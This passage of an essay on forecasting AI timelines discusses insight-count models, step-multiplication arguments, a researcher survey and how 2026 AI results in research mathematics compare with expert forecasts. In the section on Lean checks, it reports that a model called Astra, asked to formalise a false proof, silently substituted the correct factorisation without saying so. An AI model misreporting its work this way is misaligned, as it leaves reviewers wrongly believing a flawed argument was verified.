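When people asked McCarthy for a time instead, he usually said "five to 500 years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011). The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 50 years. He seems to have been more hopeful at first. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012) describes McCarthy's later opinion that human-level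 AI would take many more discoveries, because people understand their own thinking "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming".

### What share of the insights people have found

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecasting model on this idea. The group listed the major insights behind today's AI and assumed that researchers would keep finding new ones at the same pace. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, it estimated that pace by fitting a straight line to discoveries since 1945. A discovery counted only if it was at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 design for neural networks that process sequences such as sentences.

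Users then estimate what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If only insights since 1945 count, a user who says half gets a forecast of another 81 years from 2026, and one who says 80% gets a forecast of another 20. The calculation is the same as Hanson's, except that it uses a list of discoveries instead of a general impression of progress.

Users who don't want to commit to one share can choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. It gives the chance that AI needs more than *x* times as many insights as people have found so far:

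P(total > x times the number found) = x^(−α)

With α = 1, there is an even chance that the total is more than double the present number and a 10% chance that it is more than ten times as large. A smaller α makes the tail longer. The version that Epoch AI summarises gives a 4% chance of AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. At a constant pace, researchers would find about 12 times as many insights between now and 3000 as they have since 1945, so the median implies at least an even chance that AI needs more than that. Such a large number comes from the shape of the curve, and nothing in the history of the field supports it. When Epoch AI's staff compared five models, they gave this one 3% of their total weight and Cotra's biological anchors 50%.

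The assumption of a constant pace is as doubtful here as in Hanson's calculation. A count also depends on what qualifies as an insight. Someone who thought in 2010 that AI was two key insights away, and now thinks it is one away, could have been right both times if one of the two was the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models.

### Lists of unsolved problems

Critics of short timelines often name the missing pieces instead of estimating a share, and two common ones are continual learning and data efficiency. A model with continual learning would keep learning after release, as a new employee learns on the job. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release. Data efficiency means learning from few examples. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes each. Other lists include long-range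 planning, reliability and learning from video.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a more systematic list. Fortune (2026) reports that they divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and attention, and would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. A system would have to match the median person on all ten to count as AGI. In March 2026 models exceeded most people in areas such as mathematics, but were far behind even average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations.

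These lists are useful for tracking research, but the number of items on them is not the number of breakthroughs still needed. Continual learning and long-term memory may be the same problem, while reliability might need a dozen separate advances. Some gaps may not need a breakthrough. A company that replaces its models every few months gains little from one that keeps learning after release, so the lack of continual learning could partly reflect commercial priorities.

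### A survey that seems to contradict itself

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked AI researchers whether a breakthrough was missing. Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages.

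| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| AGI within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| AGI in three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% | 4 |
| AGI needs a fundamental discovery | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods may be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |

Believing that AGI needs a fundamental discovery doesn't commit anyone to a long timeline. Of the 103 respondents, 54 said that AGI needs such a discovery, and 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Unless some of them contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists, they expect the missing discovery within five years. There is no such necessary overlap for two years, because only 48 people (46.6%) thought that AGI existed or was at most two years away, and none of them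 need be among the 54.

With 103 respondents, sampling error alone could move the 52.4% by about ten percentage points in either direction. People who volunteer for an online survey may also differ from other researchers. About 44% of the respondents were from Europe and only 21% from North America.

### How long three breakthroughs take

Even an agreed count has to become a time. The simplest way is to assume that each breakthrough has a constant chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of success within *t* years is

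P(success by t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

A breakthrough with an average wait of four years has a 22% chance of arriving in any one year. Suppose three such breakthroughs are missing, perhaps one each for learning from experience, memory and social understanding. If researchers must finish one before starting the next, the average waits add up to 12 years. If they work on all three from the start, the first success comes after 4/3 years on average, the next after another 4/2 and the last after another 4, for a total of 7.3 years. If any one of the three would be enough, the average wait is 4/3 years.

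| What AI needs | Average wait | Median | 10% to 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 4 years | 2.8 | 0.4 to 9.2 |
| Three, one after another | 12 years | 10.7 | 4.4 to 21.3 |
| Three, in parallel | 7.3 years | 6.3 | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Any one of three | 1.3 years | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.1 |

How the breakthroughs depend on one another can matter more than how many there are. Ten breakthroughs pursued in parallel take 11.7 years on average, slightly less than three pursued in sequence. The figures for parallel work assume that the waits are independent. If one discovery solved three problems being worked on in parallel, the average wait would be four years instead of 7.3.

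Epoch AI's review includes a model of this parallel kind for computer emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation requires enough computing power, the money to pay for it, a good enough brain scan and the neuroscience to interpret the scan, so it becomes possible only when the last of these arrives. The median date is 2064. The model treats the requirements as independent, but better scans would probably speed up neuroscience too, which would make the date earlier.

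In practice nobody knows that the average wait is four years. Suppose it is equally likely to be two, four or eight years, and is the same for all three breakthroughs. The average total wait for the three in sequence then rises from 12 to 14 years, and the 10% to 90% range widens from 4.4–21.3 years to about 3.4–30.

### Why time already spent may not help

If the household robot needs one more breakthrough, and the average wait for one is four years, then after three years of unsuccessful research the average remaining wait is still four years. This follows from assuming a constant yearly chance of success, just as a die that hasn't shown a six in ten throws is no more likely to show one on the eleventh. A software team that has finished half of its story points has half of its work left, but the expected wait for a breakthrough doesn't shrink as researchers put in more time. It falls only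 when they find something. If the robot needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the expected wait for all of them drops from 12 years to eight when the first one arrives.

This is too pessimistic if failures teach researchers something. Ruling out bad approaches or building better experimental tools raises the chance of success in later years. More researchers would raise it too, as would AI systems that can do research.

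Failure can also move the estimated date further away if forecasters are unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose the average wait for a single breakthrough is equally likely to be two, four or eight years. At the start, the expected wait is 4.7 years. After eight years without success, a two-year average looks unlikely and an eight-year average looks likely, so the expected wait rises to 6.8 more years.

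Tom Davidson used this kind of reasoning in a model called semi-informative priors, which estimates when AI will arrive from how long people have failed to build it. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* attempts have all failed. Counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, as one failed attempt gives *n* = 70 in 2026. The chance of success is then 1.4% for the next year and about 12% for the next ten years.

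The rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a problem this hard. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 100, the ten-year figure falls to about 6%. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each researcher's year of work counts as one, a growing field makes more attempts each calendar year, so the chance per year rises. After weighing such choices, Davidson estimates a 6% chance of success by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

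### What past breakthroughs suggest about the rate

Forecasters could estimate the rate of breakthroughs from similar problems in the past. Mathematics is a convenient source of such problems because both the question and the date of its solution are usually clear.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordell conjecture | 1922 | 1983 | 61 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
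| Four-colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
| Fermat's last theorem | about 1637 | 1995 | 358 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Still open | 167 so far |

The four solved problems were open for about 160 years on average. That average makes breakthroughs look faster than they are because it leaves out the Riemann hypothesis, which has gone 167 years without a proof. If every problem has the same constant chance of being solved each year, the right estimate of the average time to a solution is the total years open across all five problems divided by the number of solutions. This is 809/4, or about 202 years.

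Famous examples also bias the estimate in the other direction. These problems became famous partly because they resisted proof for so long, and few people remember a conjecture that someone proved in a month. A fair sample would include every conjecture from a given period, famous or not. Even then, the rate might not carry over to AI research, which has far more people and money behind it than most conjectures do. It also might not carry over to future mathematics, now that AI systems have begun to prove new results.

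Another model in Epoch AI's review uses a broader base rate, drawn from the handful of times the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. Following work by Hanson, the model estimates how many times the economy will double before the next shift, and gives AI a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. The forecast depends on whether the waits between shifts follow the constant-chance curve or a Pareto curve, whose long tail makes much longer waits more likely. A forecaster must also guess the probability that AI will cause the next shift. There are too few past shifts to determine either the right curve or this probability.

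### Multiplying ten steps

Some forecasters fix the date and ask whether everything necessary will happen by then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this approach. It was written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The paper counts AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor and is already in use on a large scale. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions.

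They listed ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. The last column shows the running product of these chances.

| Step | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
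| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Only the first two rows are clearly about breakthroughs in AI, and together they leave a 24% chance. Running costs lower the probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, so AGI would have to run on roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were 80% confident that the requirement would lie within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. If that uncertainty follows a bell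 curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a requirement that low is about 17%, close to the 16% they gave.

Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With that figure and the same uncertainty, the chance of affordable running costs rises to nearly 80%. But the overall chance is still only about 2%, because the other nine steps have a combined chance of 2.5%. Someone who thinks 20% is more reasonable therefore has to disagree about several steps.

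Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise the objection that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, and reaching even 10% overall would take a mean of 79%. A forecaster who rarely assigns anything a probability above 95% will also get a lower answer just by dividing the same future into more steps.

Such products understate the probability in two situations. One is when the steps have a common cause and the forecaster forgets to assume that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of two steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying gives 25%. The true chance of both succeeding is 41%, because success at one step is good evidence that research is easy.

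The product is also too low when a listed step isn't necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps general enough to cover different algorithms and types of AI, except that they assume AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. Their requirement that AGI learn faster than people is still open to doubt. A machine that learned a job at human speed could then be copied any number of times, so slow learning would matter less if it started early enough.

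Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to the common-cause problem by saying that their estimates take earlier success into account. They expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also expect it to face more regulation and greater risks of war and engineered pandemics, so success at one step makes some of the others harder. This answers the general objection, though readers can still doubt the individual numbers. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research substantially would raise several of the later estimates, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think physical limits on energy efficiency would prevent much of that gain in hardware.

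Multiplying the chances of separate breakthroughs can even overestimate the chance of getting them all by a fixed deadline. Suppose the deadline is 17 years away for the three breakthroughs with average waits of four years each. Each has a 98.6% chance of arriving within 17 years of when work on it starts, and multiplying the three chances gives 96%. This is correct if researchers work on all three at once. If they must work on them one after another, the chance is only 80%, because any delay in the first leaves less time for the other two.

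## Research mathematics: forecasts set against results

Waiting times for past proofs are a weak guide to how quickly AI will produce new ones, but people have also forecast AI's progress in mathematics directly. They predicted how well it would do on hard problems whose authors already knew the answers, and when it would solve famous open problems. By late 2026, AI companies had announced results of both kinds, so the sizes of the forecast errors can be compared within one field.

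### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred problems written by mathematicians. The problems are unpublished, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in training. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

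In 2025, 23% of the experts on the LEAP panel and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He reports that AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The size of Todd's error depends on the measure. The score of 94% is 2.9 times his forecast for 2026, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 3.1. The difference is much larger in odds, since 94 to 6 is about 33 times 32 to 68. Time is the most useful measure here because open problems have solution dates but no scores. Todd allowed about 16 months for AI to reach 32%, and it took less than five. He allowed more than five years for 97%, and AI came within three points of that in 13 months. He therefore overestimated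 the times by factors of more than 3 and about 5, respectively.

Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, between the two scores that Todd reports. Wrong entries in an answer key limit the score a model can reach, because it gets no credit for solving those problems correctly. If a third of the entries were wrong, for example, a perfect solver would score 67% before the correction and 100% after it. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from the correction. The 2025 forecasters were predicting scores on the older set.

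Forecasters also underestimated progress in competition mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three former medallists graded its proofs for OpenAI and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Bettors on prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year at under 20%, although the markets' criteria were slightly stricter.

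### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous open problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, before 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*).

The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd. LEAP asked about a less demanding milestone, that AI would either solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%, Wladawsky-Berger reports on his technology blog. He also reports a median of 20% by 2030 for "a highly complex mathematical problem", presumably the same question. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

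In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven. If that claim counts, the forecasts have the following Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

| Forecast | Deadline | Chance given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | December 2027 | 7% | 1.73 |
| Median LEAP expert | 2030 | 20% | 1.28 |
| Lower quartile of LEAP experts | 2040 | 30% | 0.98 |
| Median LEAP expert | 2040 | 60% | 0.32 |
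| Upper quartile of LEAP experts | 2040 | 81% | 0.07 |

A forecast's score depends as much on the deadline as on the forecaster. The median expert's forecasts of the same event score badly for 2030 and fairly well for 2040. Todd has the worst score partly because his deadline was the earliest. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, but he thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

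Few people predicted such a result, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did in July 2025. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But many public figures make bold predictions, so one of them was likely to be right, and a single correct forecast is weak evidence of Schmidt's skill.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe it. Clay accepts a proof of any of four statements, labelled A to D. A and B say that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, say that it can break down.

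On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D by an internal model that the company describes as much more capable than its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It gave all the open prize problems, along with some easier questions, to groups of AI agents that could run code and message one another. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.

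OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

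People therefore chose the problem and guided the search, although the agents found the proof. The result clearly meets LEAP's condition, but AI Impacts' milestone arguably allows less human help. The agents also wrote an exceptional amount, about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on Navier–Stokes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a budget of one million tokens per attempt for models working on its own set of open problems, so OpenAI used about 130,000 times as many.

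### What the Lean check established

Lean confirms that code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem, and Lean cannot check whether the code follows the argument in an accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean check can confirm a claim even when the original proof is wrong. They gave Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the code passed.

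Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the code needs five. The bound and the argument for a pressure estimate also differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they think the paper needs the same peer review as any other. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

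Mathematical institutions have been cautious. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society wrote in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the problem "may finally have been resolved". Clay said the next day that it had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted, so Clay could not recognise this one before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

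### Later claims and how far people have checked them

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The ratio of about one family per 11 problems isn't a success rate, because a family can contain several results or several proofs of one result, and because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

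Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. OpenAI consulted a group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how easily the model found the proofs, which matters for forecasting how many more will follow.

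Three more claims about Millennium Prize Problems followed. The table shows how far people had checked each of the main claims by late November 2026.

| Claim | Announced | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force (OpenAI) | September | The Lean code passes, but the paper differs from it |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | October | Lean versions of many, and little independent review |
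| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | October | Five physicists whom OpenAI chose matched the Lean code to the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge, using Claude) | November | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | November | The team has not released data needed for a key step |

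The Yang–Mills result covers only half of that prize problem. It shows that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically sound, but does not address the "mass gap", the claim that these equations predict no massless particles.

The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has read all of it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain that it was correct. The article also says that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code states the right problem. However, an earlier article in the newspaper quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certify that it does. If the proof is correct, all five famous problems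 used earlier to estimate waiting times have been solved, and the estimated average wait falls from about 202 years to 162.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements don't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test, based on the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, selected 68 of the 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

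A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. With so few successes, sampling error alone means Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It succeeded every time on the two it had already solved (six out of six and four out of four), and solved each of the other three in one or two attempts out of three or four. The 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved on each attempt, the successes would have been spread much more evenly. Repeated attempts help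 with a problem the model can only just solve, but may be useless for one that needs an idea the model cannot find.

The test probably understates how much mathematics Astra can do, because a correct proof scores nothing until the model has also written it in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took up 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it included a proof of an advanced result from first principles.

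By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The share solved rose from zero to 25% in about two months. This count includes solutions by any method and at any cost, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's 3%.

### Did the difficulty ratings help?

Forecasting which open problems AI will solve first requires a way to rank them. When Epoch AI launched a collection of open problems separate from *FrontierMath*, it asked whether the problems AI had already solved were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Open problems vary widely in both. Some Erdős problems stayed open for decades because hardly anyone worked on them, and turned out to need only modest effort.

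Epoch AI relied on mathematicians, especially an editorial board, to sort the problems in the new collection into tiers by significance. The tiers measure how much a solution would matter and are only an indirect forecast of the effort it would take. Bloom considered both when he chose his 68 problems, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found them.

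His selection seems to have identified hard problems. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026, although it had solved a number of easier ones. But he already knew which problems AI had solved when he made that estimate, so it isn't an independent test of his judgement. His selection also couldn't be used to predict which of the 68 would be solved first, since they all had the same rating. Astra solved one for as little as $47 and made no progress towards a verified proof of most of the others.

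A proper test would fix the ratings in advance, give every tier the same budget, and compare the share of problems solved in each. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem in its tiered collection, and the results could eventually provide those figures. Ratings of significance might still predict poorly, because models may have more existing theory to draw on for a problem central to a field than for an obscure one.

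### Were forecasts worse for open problems?

The table compares how long forecasters expected to wait with how long they waited. In the LEAP row, the 50% date is mid-2038, assuming the probability rises in a straight line from 20% at the end of 2030 to 60% at the end of 2040. The last two rows also depend on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim being correct.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
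|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | 16 months | Under 5 months | Over 3 |
| 97% on FrontierMath | Todd | Over 5 years | 13 months (to reach 94%) | About 5 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | Median LEAP expert | 12 to 13 years | About 1 year | About 12 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | AI Impacts, median | 30 years | Under 2 years | About 17 |

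All four forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and the two for open problems were off by much more. The factor of 17 depends on what counts as success. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, by OpenAI, mentions that the company announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. If that problem was important enough to count, the wait was 17 months and the factor is about 21. If a result counts only once Clay accepts it, the wait will be at least three and three-quarter years and the factor at most 8. Even a factor of 8 is larger than the errors for FrontierMath.

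The rows come from different people, who may also have differed in their general optimism about AI. Todd made forecasts of both kinds, which should allow a fairer comparison, but his 7% first has to be converted into a 50% date. Assuming he gave it in August 2025, 7% in 28 months implies a 50% date about 22 years away if he thought the chance was the same every year, and he was wrong by a factor of about 20. If he thought the yearly chance would double every year, the 50% date was a little over five years away, and the factor is about 5, the same as for FrontierMath. Whether he misjudged breakthroughs more than routine progress therefore depends on how he expected the yearly chance to change, which he didn't say.

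Mathematics also isn't representative of AI forecasting as a whole, because forecasters underestimated AI throughout mathematics but not in every other area. In 2016, researchers predicted that a machine would fold laundry by a date that passed years ago. Todd expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and thinks this may have been too optimistic.

### How much one success can show

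A solved Millennium problem proves that AI can solve at least one such problem with enough computation and some human guidance, but it is weaker evidence about how often AI will do so. If the researchers' 30-year median were right and the chance of success were the same every year, the chance of a solution within 21 months would have been about 4%. With a three-year median, it would have been about 33%, roughly eight times as high. Someone who had thought the 30-year median ten times as plausible as the three-year median should now consider the two almost equally plausible.

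The later claims strengthen the case for a short wait, but they are not independent. Several came from OpenAI's internal models within a few weeks of each other, and Alpöge worked on both November claims. A single improvement in models or methods could have produced most of them.

The contrast between the benchmarks shows why one success can mislead. In September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, while the best fixed-budget score on Bloom's open problems was 3%. Todd had expected AI to do better on problems with known answers than on those needing new insights, and for typical hard problems he was right. But the date of the first solution to a Millennium problem depends on the problem that best suits AI and on the largest effort anyone makes. OpenAI tried every open prize problem and then concentrated its agents on the one that looked most promising. A forecast based on how AI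 would handle an average problem would have put that first success much too late.

Some famous problems may also have needed fewer new ideas than forecasters assumed. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, much of the remaining work was grind, which a company with thousands of agents could do in weeks. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".
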